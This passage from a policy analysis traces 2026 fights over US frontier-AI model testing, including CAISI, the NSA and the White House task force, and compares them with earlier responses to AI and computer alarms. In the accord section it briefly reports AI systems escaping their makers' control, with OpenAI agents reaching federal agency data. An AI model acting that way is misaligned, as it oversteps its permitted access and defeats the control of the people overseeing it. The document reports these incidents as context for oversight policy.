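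But the NSA has its own conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign networks as part of its job, so it may want to keep a software flaw secret and use it. A developer whose model finds such a flaw would usually want the software's maker to fix it. The June order's tests are also narrower than CAISI's because they cover only hacking.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have weakened his department's position before the argument became public. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarizing a report by the news site The Information, says he invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI around April. The source was a senior Commerce official. The invitation would explain how Cairncross, who has no formal authority over Commerce, could tell one of its offices in June to stop publishing. It would also mean Cairncross was helping to run CAISI at about the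 time his own office was proposing a bigger center elsewhere.

On paper, the June order settled the matter in the NSA's favor. The Wall Street Journal described the order as a victory for Bessent and Cairncross, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. (The Next Web reported that the abandoned May draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate. That is hard to square with the leaked text, which is nearly identical to the signed order.)

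Commerce kept more of the work than the order suggests. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the voluntary reviews were "managed within the Commerce Department" and had already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Earlier accounts had described various officials conducting the reviews, with no single office in charge, and the NSA was also examining unreleased models. These accounts would all fit if the NSA chooses the models and runs the secret tests while Commerce deals with the companies. Outsiders can't confirm this while the framework for the reviews remains unpublished.

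Nearly everyone named in this dispute was a Trump political appointee, including Lutnick, Bessent, Cairncross, Kratsios and most of the aides who wanted less oversight. In these accounts, career staff mainly receive instructions, such as the order to take down a web page. Dean Ball worried about a different problem, in which career officials bury an appointee's plan in comments. Career staff may have resisted in ways nobody reported, and some may be among the anonymous sources. But Lutnick and Cairncross would have had the same disagreement even if the president had replaced all the career staff.

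### The accord and the order of September 29

The next reorganization followed a different kind of alarm. In September, journalists reported several cases of AI systems escaping their makers' control, including the OpenAI agents that reached data at federal agencies. In response, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News.

On September 29, nearly two dozen technology leaders had lunch with Trump at the White House to discuss the risks of AI. Trump and six companies signed the voluntary accord that day. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord has four layers of oversight and that officials were considering giving it legal force.

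Mythos had led the government to seek more testing of its own, but the September incidents led it to rely more on the companies. That is surprising, because the incidents were evidence that the companies' own controls had failed. The administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies keep their promises, but Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office, gave Curi one answer. He and other officials think outside audits and reports to a company's board have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to traditional government oversight. Securities law would make it risky for a board that has read a bad audit to tell investors that all is well. But it mainly punishes companies for misleading investors, so a company could disclose a danger honestly and release the model anyway.

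A few hours after the lunch, Trump signed the "super intelligence" order, which covers all official communications, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). NIST complied quickly. Its main web page on AI is now called *Super intelligence* and was last edited on the afternoon of September 30.

By October 12, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its second new name in 16 months. The public accounts do not describe any new money or powers with the change.

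### The task force and its coordinator

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's AI work (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and also became the administration's "AI czar". The other leaders include Kupor and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. The group has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It can make recommendations, but the president or a department has to act on them.

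One of its jobs is to put the accord into practice. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organization to write safety and security standards. Clayton knows this approach from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term. American stockbrokers have a private regulator that writes rules and fines members who break them, but Congress provided for such regulators by statute, and the SEC supervises this one. An AI version without a statute would have much less power over a company that decided to leave.

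The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15, and has 120 days to finish its work, reports Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. The group also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three areas of risk:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses
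- control of models and accountability for them

This is a wider set of dangers than the June order covers. It brings back biological risks, which the Action Plan had included, and adds the loss of control that had caused alarm in September.

The task force has to reconcile many of the same people who fought over testing in the spring. Curi places Bessent and Wiles among those who quietly encouraged some oversight, and David Sacks and Michael among those wary of new rules. Kupor said there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win, but he also suggested the group might divide AI regulation among several agencies. CAISI's role could therefore change again in February.

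### The plan to move officials to the White House

While the task force was getting started, the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters reported that a White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. By November 8, two former government officials had told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear from either account whether the three officials had moved.

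An informal reporting line is quick to set up but doesn't replace the formal one. In October 2026, at least six senior officials had some say over frontier model testing.

| Official | Role in testing |
|---|---|
| NIST's director | Acting director of CAISSI |
| Commerce secretary | Heads the department that houses CAISSI and manages the reviews |
| OSTP's director and the national cyber director | Due to supervise three of CAISSI's senior officials |
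| NSA's director | Decides which models are covered |
| Director of national intelligence | Coordinates AI policy and leads the task force |

Until early November, Wiles, the White House chief of staff, kept these officials working together. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" over the previous eight months, coordinating the many departments and agencies involved. On November 6, three days after the midterm elections, Trump announced that Wiles would move to another role (Phillips, 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*). Stephen Miller, a longtime Trump adviser, replaced her (Barmann, 2026, *Susie Wiles, First-Ever Female Chief of Staff at the White House*).

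Wiles's departure reportedly left a "void" even though the government already had a formal AI coordinator, Clayton, who had held that job for about a month. Wiles's influence over AI policy came from running the White House staff and having Trump's trust, neither of which came with Clayton's title. Miller took over Wiles's position but would not necessarily spend as much time on AI.

### How instability reduces the value of long projects

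Suppose a policy has a 95 percent chance of surviving each month, regardless of what happened in earlier months. Its chance of surviving a full year is 54 percent (0.95^12), and its chance of surviving two years is 29 percent. A team that starts a two-year project under this policy has less than a one-in-three chance of finishing something the government still wants.

| Chance of surviving each month | Still wanted after 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
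|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 97 percent | 89 percent | 79 percent |
| 95 percent | 86 percent | 54 percent | 29 percent |
| 90 percent | 73 percent | 28 percent | 8 percent |

Instability can ruin a two-year project but hardly affects a three-month one. The center can run existing tests on a new Chinese model in weeks, but a reliable test of whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon takes much longer, because it requires specialists, secure facilities and trials with human participants. A manager who expects another reorganization has good reason to choose the quick evaluation, even if the slower project matters more.

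Managers can reduce the risk by dividing a project into stages that are useful on their own. Under the 95 percent assumption, a two-year project that delivers an eighth of its value every three months would deliver about 53 percent of the total on average, compared with 29 percent if it delivered everything at the end. Some work can't be divided this way, such as building a secure laboratory, which is not much use half-finished.

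The 95 percent figure is only an assumption, and the risk is unlikely to be the same every month. Elections, new alarms and staff changes probably raise it. A canceled project may also leave behind trained people or test methods that the next policy can use. Some parts of the center's work have been much more durable than others. Its directors and instructions changed within months, but voluntary testing continued through a change of president, two new names and an order that put another agency in the lead.

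### Why officials become experts, and why they leave

Officials face the same calculation when they decide whether to learn a difficult subject. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty modeled this decision in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007). In their model, expertise takes effort to acquire and has little value outside the job. Some officials, the "zealots", care about policy, while the "slackers" do not. Legislators can encourage officials to gain expertise by giving them the freedom to act on what they learn. This reward works only on zealots, and only if they expect to keep their jobs and influence long enough to use that freedom.

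In a simple model, an official benefits from learning a subject only if the policy still exists a year later. If the policy has a 54 percent chance of surviving that year, the benefit has to be worth at least 1.85 times the effort. If the benefit takes two years to arrive, and the policy has the same chance of surviving each year, it has to be worth at least 3.4 times the effort. This instability means that fewer officials will think the effort worthwhile, and those who do will tend to care unusually strongly about the policy.

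CAISI's staff lost discretion as well as stability. After June they could still test models, but the NSA's director decided which ones the official review covered, and White House officials decided what the public could read. An evaluator who joined to influence how companies release their models would have had less reason to stay. ABC News reports that staff have left the center, but not how many or why, so it is unclear how many left because of the changes in control.

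The model fits AI testing badly in one respect, because companies pay more than government does for skill at evaluating frontier models. Staff therefore have a reason to learn even in an unstable agency, but they can easily take what they learn elsewhere. The knowledge most at risk is the kind useful only inside government, such as which foreign hackers could exploit a particular ability, or what evidence a commerce secretary needs before restricting a model.

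Gailmard and Patty also concluded that a government cannot easily find experts who have no views about policy, because people without such views have little reason to become experts. The White House treated Burns's work at Anthropic as a reason for distrust. It could keep out everyone with a similar background, but would then have to choose among people who know less about the models.

### What companies can and cannot count on

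In October, a developer whose new model got a favorable test result from CAISSI could still face the NSA's review, export controls or a White House request to wait.

Commerce restricted Fable 5 even though, by Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers thought the model's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. A developer might reasonably conclude that calling Bessent or Wiles was more useful than spending time with the testers. If enough companies agree, the center will learn less from them, and officials will have to make more decisions without its help.

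So far, companies do not seem to have withdrawn. Google's model went through review after the May announcement had disappeared, the June order had passed over CAISI and Fall had resigned. Companies may cooperate because it burdens them little compared with the risk of angering the administration, especially since the June export controls. In that case, they will keep sending models to whoever asks, but may share only as much as they have to.

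### What closeness to the White House could bring

The center has a $10 million annual budget, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If each employee cost $250,000 including benefits and office space, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Some observers therefore think a closer connection to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more funding, ABC News reports.

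Kratsios and Cairncross cannot easily supply the money themselves, but they can try to persuade OMB to ask for more in the president's budget, which Congress would still have to approve. Even a small line in that budget would make a big difference to an office this size.

The center could gain influence before it gains funding. Someone who reports to Kratsios or Cairncross has a better chance of explaining what a test result means before a decision is made than someone whose memo must first pass through NIST and Commerce. This might even reduce sudden reversals, if senior officials learned earlier which warnings were serious.

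Being close to a decision-maker does not always give testers influence. CAISI was already part of Commerce when Lutnick restricted Fable 5, but the public accounts do not show how much its testers affected the decision. Moving three people to the White House would help only if officials there wanted to hear from them before acting.

Critics of the move worry more that officials could compromise the center's independence by altering or suppressing findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the nonprofit Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" making policy for the public's benefit. However, the center was never as independent as a court or a central bank. Commerce is also a political department, and Lutnick could have suppressed findings there too.

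Publishing results probably matters more for the testers' independence than which agency they work in. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, answers to a political appointee, but it publishes its results, so buyers and rival manufacturers can notice if a score looks wrong. If CAISI regularly published even short summaries of its tests, a White House official who wanted to soften a result would have to do it in a document that the developer, its competitors and Congress could read.

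## Earlier alarms and other governments

The turmoil over model testing in 2026 might be unique to the Trump administration, whose senior officials distrusted Anthropic and often disagreed with one another. Earlier alarms and other governments' responses help test this. President Ronald Reagan worried about hackers in 1983, Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and Britain has kept the same testing institute through a change of government. The American response to the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 is a weaker test because Trump was also in charge then, but the alarm was different and the Biden administration had written most of the policy.

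### WarGames and the computer security directive

At a White House meeting on June 8, 1983 (the date given by MEL Magazine), Reagan described the plot of *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a world war. Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, in an extract published by Barnes & Noble, recounts that Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. Vessey answered a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months of memos and working groups followed, ending in National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed on September 17, 1984.

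Specialists had known about the problem for years, but it was news to senior officials. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had warned in 1967 that secrets were not safe on computers shared over a network, and the film's writers had consulted him.

The film was probably not the directive's only cause. President Carter had issued a policy on protecting telecommunications in 1977, and in late August 1983 a National Security Council aide convened a small group to rewrite it. The CIA's copy of the resulting draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), has a cover note stating that the NSA had prepared the first version. According to the note, extending the policy to computers greatly changed its scope, and the NSA's proposed role was controversial. The group first met 12 weeks after Reagan's question, so the film may well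 have prompted the rewrite. But the NSA also wanted the job. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the privacy group EPIC, cites an NSA memo saying that the agency "engineered" the directive. According to Kaplan (2016), the directive's main author was Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had once been an NSA analyst. Kingdon's theory fits this case better than it fits the June 2026 order, because the NSA wanted a larger role and Reagan's worry gave it a chance to seek one.

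Carter's policy had made the Commerce Department responsible for protecting unclassified government communications. The new directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), required the NSA's director to "review and approve all standards" for securing government computers. It also covered sensitive but unclassified information, which civilian agencies hold in large amounts.

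Those agencies carried on much as before. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's report on the bill, *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), describes a 1985 GAO survey that found all 25 civilian systems it examined vulnerable to abuse. Only two offered adequate training. Thirteen months after Reagan signed the directive, the health department's inspector general, who led a government-wide study of computer crime, told Congress, "I haven't seen it". An official at the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which wrote computer standards for civilian agencies, testified that the directive had done little harm to the bureau's work.

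The dispute grew when officials tried to use the directive more broadly. In October 1986, National Security Adviser John Poindexter issued a policy that defined sensitive information broadly enough to include economic, agricultural and technological data. Database companies, bankers, engineers and civil liberties lawyers objected. Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, negotiated with the congressional committees and withdrew the policy after 138 days, but the directive stayed in force.

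Congress took longer but had a more lasting effect. Representative Dan Glickman's first bill failed in 1986. A second became law on January 8, 1988, as the *Computer Security Act of 1987*, four years and seven months after Reagan's question. It made NBS, which Congress renamed NIST later that year, responsible for standards protecting unclassified federal systems and left the NSA to give technical advice. In 1990, President George H. W. Bush revised Reagan's directive (National Security Council letter, 1992), and the new version dealt with national security systems.

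The statute did not settle how NIST and the NSA would work together. NIST had far fewer specialists, and in 1989 the two agencies signed a memorandum about this. It did not legally bind the commerce secretary, but GAO's Milton Socolar told Congress that it would probably define the agencies' future relationship (Socolar, 1989). The act also required agencies to write security plans, but GAO's *Computer Security* (1990) found that the planning did little to improve security. Officials blamed tight budgets and a lack of support from top managers. By January 1992, agencies reported that they had put about 88 percent of the planned controls in place for 27 systems, though GAO (1992) did not verify this.

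NIST still writes the security standards for civilian federal computers. The June 2026 order gave the NSA the decisive role in a related field. The earlier settlement did not prevent this because the law Congress had passed covered the government's own computers, not companies' AI models.

### Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT

Italy acted faster because it had a regulator with the power to intervene. On March 20, 2023, a data breach at ChatGPT exposed some users' personal details and queries. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked its service there. The alarm was more about privacy than about what the model could do, so it only loosely fits the definition of a capability alarm, but it did involve a new AI system that had spread much faster than officials expected.

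The Garante used Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists its main objections, which were that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate statements about people and did not check users' ages.

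The authority already had the necessary powers and staff, and in February it had issued a similar order against the companion chatbot Replika. Even so, its president signed the ChatGPT order alone as an emergency measure, and the other board members ratified it nine days later. The lawyer Carlo Blengino complained on a mailing list that the order gave no reason for the urgency (quoted in Benedetto, 2023). His complaint is reasonable, since ChatGPT had been available for four months and most of the objections applied from its first day.

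OpenAI offered to cooperate, and on April 11 the Garante set nine conditions. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) required the company to meet seven of them by April 30:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training
- let people object to that use, whether or not they had an account
- let people correct false statements about them, or have their data deleted
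- show users the privacy notice before they registered
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training
- let users keep their conversations out of training
- ask users their age and turn away minors

The age check in the last of these conditions relied on the age users typed in, and OpenAI had until May 31 just to submit a plan for the harder task of verifying it. The company also had to run a public information campaign. ChatGPT returned on April 28, 29 days after the ban, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

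The formal case took much longer, and the regulator lost it in court. The Garante opened proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November, partly for failing to carry out the information campaign as ordered. On March 18, 2026, a court in Rome annulled the decision (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a European base deals mainly with the authority of the country where that base is. Ireland's authority had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on February 15, 2024, just 20 days after the Italian proceedings began, and the court held that the Garante should have transferred the case. The court rejected the Garante's argument that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

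The ruling leaves the original ban largely untouched, since no European authority was OpenAI's lead regulator in March 2023. The Garante would have avoided this problem if it had finished its case within ten months. The quick ban also achieved more than the slow case. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the ban got OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks within weeks, and that no other European authority has issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period.

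The Garante also blocked DeepSeek's chatbot under the same law in January 2025, and that ban was still in force in March 2026. DeepSeek had not engaged with the GDPR's requirements. The ChatGPT ban was short mainly because OpenAI had something to offer the Garante in return for lifting it.

### DeepSeek and the H20 chip

On January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and anyone could download it. A week later, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

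Governments first banned DeepSeek's app from their own devices. Texas did so on January 31, and Taiwan and Australia imposed similar bans within days. In March, bureaus of the US Commerce Department told their staff not to use the app. Officials could copy their earlier response to TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app that Congress had banned from federal devices in 2022. These measures protected government data from a Chinese company but had no effect on DeepSeek's ability to train models, which was what had alarmed investors.

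Chip exports mattered more. On April 9, 79 days after R1's release, the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia disclosed the requirement the following week and warned that it might cost the company $5.5 billion.

The H20 was an obvious next target for chip controls even without DeepSeek's R1, although the order of events suggests that DeepSeek caused the restriction. The controls had already been tightening for more than two years. The Biden administration restricted advanced chips in October 2022. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China, and when the administration restricted those too in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the new limits. Further controls followed in December 2024 and January 2025, and Biden's officials had also discussed restricting the H20 before they left office.

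DeepSeek probably still affected the timing. The existing limits were based mainly on how many calculations a chip could perform. The H20 was weak by that measure but had fast memory, which matters greatly when a model writes out long chains of reasoning. R1 made that use of chips look much more important, and Chinese companies ordered more H20s after its release. Members of Congress cited DeepSeek when they called for a ban in late January. However, Nvidia said the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

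The reversal is even harder to explain by anything DeepSeek did. On July 14, 96 days after the restriction, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. DeepSeek had released a stronger version of R1 in May, so the reason for concern had grown. But the trade relationship had changed. Washington was negotiating for Chinese exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick publicly linked the chip decision to those talks. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a 25 percent share. Commerce changed its licensing policy to allow such sales in January 2026, while leaving the underlying controls in place.

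Almost two years after R1, the measure most closely tied to the alarm is no longer in force, while the older system of chip controls remains. Congress also made one of the device bans more permanent through a December 2025 defense law that required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

### Britain's testing institute

Britain responded early to the first wave of concern about ChatGPT by creating an organization. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before Lutnick renamed the American center.

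Like the American center, the institute outlasted the government that created it and depends on developers' cooperation, but the two governments provided different support. The institute received £240 million in the 2025 spending review, according to *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report by Britain's technology department, DSIT. It has more than 100 technical staff, including former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A government team that includes technology-industry recruiters found many of them. The White House, by contrast, forced out Collin Burns over his own work at AI companies.

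When Mythos appeared, the institute could therefore test it and publish results. Skilled staff can tell ministers what a model does, but they cannot stop a foreign government from withdrawing it. On their face, the American export controls of June 12 applied even to British officials testing Anthropic's newest models.

Britain's counterpart to the American Action Plan, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, contains 50 recommendations. A year later the government reported that it had met 38 of them, or 76 percent. The Wilson Center's figure for the American plan was 7 percent, but that was a stricter count by outsiders, while DSIT was assessing its own work. Outside counts of Biden's order were lower than official ones, which is a reason to expect that independent reviewers would give Britain a lower score too.

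Some British results are easy to see. A national supercomputer opened in Bristol in July 2025, and AI now assists with a third of chest X-rays in the public health service. Other actions counted as met are only first steps. The government had designated five "AI Growth Zones" for data centers but still listed moving them "from designation to delivery" as work to do. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. The government had also passed little binding AI legislation, which the firm attributed partly to the chilling effect of American policy.

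DSIT published its count on January 29, 2026, ten weeks before Mythos. The count shows that British departments kept working on a plan through a year with no major interruption, but it doesn't show how they would have coped with one.

### The European Union's wait for Mythos

The EU had the most extensive AI law but at first the least access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Its AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to request information about powerful models and to evaluate them, but the enforcement powers only began in August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos. According to the IAPP, a Commission spokesman said in the spring that from August "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". It is debatable whether the act covers a model that its developer has not put on the European market.

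Meanwhile, euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access to Mythos because it had found flaws in software that European banks and governments use, The Next Web (2026) reported. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). That weekend, nearly eight weeks after the announcement, Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) describes this as the first expansion of access beyond the United States and Britain.

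PPC Land (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic told the Commission it needed permission to share its Mythos model from the American government, which generally opposed giving other governments access. Developers' choices also mattered, since OpenAI had already given the Commission access to its cyber model in May. After Anthropic offered ENISA access, the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

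The American export controls came less than two weeks later. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) says the episode confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about a "kill switch" in Washington. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the shutdown, called for greater European digital autonomy. European governments' alarm had shifted from the model's capabilities to Washington's power to turn it off.

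### Which differences mattered

| Case | Trigger | First action | Time taken | Work already under way | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1983 | Reagan's question about *WarGames* | NSDD-145 | 15 months | Carter's telecommunications policy; NBS standards | Civilian responsibility for unclassified systems, set by the 1987 act |
| Italy, 2023 | ChatGPT data breach | Order to stop processing data | 10 days | Enforcement of the GDPR; order against Replika | Privacy notice, opt-out and age checks; no fine |
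| United States, 2025 | Release of DeepSeek R1 | Texas device ban; H20 license requirement | 11 days; 79 days | Chip controls since 2022; TikTok device bans | Older chip controls; Pentagon ban on DeepSeek; H20 restriction relaxed after 96 days |
| Britain, 2023 | Spread of ChatGPT | Taskforce on advanced AI | About five months | A policy paper on AI regulation | A testing institute with over 100 technical staff |
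| European Union, 2026 | Mythos | Request for access | Nearly eight weeks until an offer | AI Act, with enforcement powers due in August | Terms of access still under negotiation in June |

Governments other than Trump's have also paid attention late and then acted suddenly. Reagan asked about a danger that specialists had described 16 years earlier, and the Garante declared an emergency over a service that had been running for four months. Officials in both countries later withdrew or relaxed part of what they had done. But in none of these cases did policy shift as often as the Trump administration's policy toward Anthropic, which changed direction three times in about four months. That volatility may be particular to this administration, or to a period in which important new models come out every few weeks.

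Changes of leader explain little about why governments reversed or kept their policies. The same president and commerce secretary imposed the H20 restriction and then relaxed it. Britain kept its institute after its governing party changed, and American chip controls stayed in force after the administration that wrote them left office. New leaders sometimes made a retreat easier, as when Carlucci withdrew Poindexter's policy, but Congress was already pressing for that withdrawal.

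Statutory authority did more to determine which arrangements lasted. Reagan gave the NSA responsibility for civilian computer security, but that arrangement lasted only a little over three years before Congress replaced it with a division of labor that has lasted almost four decades. Existing law also let Italy act in ten days without having to invent a new power. But the law has to be in force when the alarm comes, and the EU's was not. It can also limit the regulator as well as the company, as happened to the Garante in Rome.

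The quality of a government's first response seems to depend most on having a standing institution with its own technical staff. Britain's institute could measure what Mythos did while European officials were still asking to see it. The effects of the staff and the institution are hard to separate, since experts need somewhere to work. NIST's experience after 1988 suggests that legal responsibility alone helps less, since NIST had it but the NSA had most of the specialists.

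This ranking rests on five cases, and the differences between them favor Britain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia are American companies. The US government can shut off a model or stop a chip shipment with a letter, and it both imposed and lifted such restrictions within weeks. Britain has no such power over these companies, so some of its steadiness may come from having fewer decisions it could reverse.

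## Whether to wait and react or to plan ahead

Britain began building its testing institute three years before Mythos, without knowing what it would have to test. Writing rules that early is harder, because a rule has to describe the danger it covers. The Trump administration has defended waiting on these grounds. Critics reply that waiting leads to hasty rules that are worse than early ones.

### The case for waiting

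Scott Kupor, the federal personnel chief who helps lead Trump's AI task force, told Curi that the worst course would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and write rules that have unintended consequences. Kupor thinks rigid legislation could be obsolete as soon as Congress passed it. The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan notes, and can change its advice much more easily than Congress can amend a law.

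The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can still change it, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. Once the harm is obvious, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his argument. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, early knowledge is poor because new technologies are still changing, and their effects appear only as people deploy them widely and build them into social and economic life.

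Early AI rules have already left out things they needed to cover. The EU's AI Act needed late additions for generative models, and American chip controls did not account for the H20's fast memory.

Rules based on the computing power used to train a model could go out of date even faster. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. To keep covering equally capable models, regulators would have to cut a threshold to between 1/9 and 1/3,600 of its original level within two years.

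Waiting also gives people time to change their minds. Dean Ball opposed California's SB 1047, an early state bill on AI safety, but supported its successor, SB 53. An alarm can change minds faster. In August 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems to a pending bill, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI by mid-September. But Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the time for passing anything before the November elections had essentially run out. An alarm can therefore win support for a law when Congress has too little time left to pass it.

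Officials learn more by waiting only if someone is collecting evidence, and legislators and businesses need to see that evidence to learn from it too. In June, the White House told CAISI to pause its public reports, so people outside the executive branch learned less over the following months than they could have.

### The case against waiting

Governments that delay can lose some options permanently. Barnett lists 15 developments that would make it harder for governments to restrain AI later, such as the spread of AI chips to hidden sites. Barnett considers five almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, and another six difficult. These are one researcher's judgments, and Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favors an international halt to the development of more capable AI. But even a government that opposes restrictions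 today might want to keep the ability to impose them.

Officials who act under pressure also tend to consult fewer people. Commerce, for example, skipped interagency review before it sent its broad export-control letter on June 12. People with access to the president have an advantage, as the canceled signing in May showed. Haste does not explain every poor decision, though. Trump's February ban on Anthropic followed a contract dispute, and the Pentagon had set the deadline itself.

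Frazier and Rozenshtein argued on May 26, five days after the canceled signing, that the real choice was between well-considered rules now and "indiscriminate and panicked" ones later. If a serious AI-enabled cyberattack came first, they expected the White House to improvise under immense political pressure and to overreach. They also conceded that the draft order had costs:

- A developer that joined the 90-day review would release its models later than one that did not.
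- CAISI might not have the resources to review every model.
- Officials could pick winners by helping to choose which companies got early access.
- A voluntary program could become the template for a mandatory one.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy organization, pointed out that companies released six models in one recent three-month span. At that rate, a 90-day review would leave CAISI with about six models under review at any time. The 30-day window in the signed order reduces that to about two, but testers must still examine two new models a month and have less time for each.

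Events soon tested the argument that modest rules prevent panicked ones. Trump signed the modest order on June 2, and ten days later Commerce imposed the export controls anyway. Frazier and Rozenshtein could reply that agencies had not yet built the review process, so the government had no procedure to follow. That is a good reason to start earlier, but it also means that an order alone offers little protection against haste. Frazier and Rozenshtein had also conceded that the rules could drift toward becoming mandatory. That drift began within weeks, when Commerce's export-control chief warned developers against skipping the voluntary process.

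According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge's remedies for the dilemma include keeping several technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to mistakes. Collingridge did not conclude that governments should always act early. By this standard, governments should prefer measures that they can correct easily and with little harm. Quick reversal does not prevent all harm, since the export controls lasted just 18 days but still took a defensive tool away from allies.

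Kupor's objection applies most strongly to laws that fix technical details for years. It applies much less to hiring testers, agreeing on who will confirm a dangerous result, or rehearsing a response, because these depend less on guessing what the next model will do.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment specifies a response before anyone knows when it will be necessary. If a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not ready. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example about chemical and biological weapons:

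1. Choose a "tripwire", the capability that makes extra protection necessary. In this case, it is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.
2. Design tests for it. The ideal experiment would ask people to build a weapon with and without the model's help. Because that would be dangerous, testers use harmless substitutes in a laboratory or, more often, written questions.
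3. Set the alarm below the tripwire. The practical tests are easier than the real task, so a high score is a warning that the model may be close.
4. Specify the protections. Determined users must be unable to get the dangerous advice, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights.
5. Stop deployment, and if necessary development, until the protections work.

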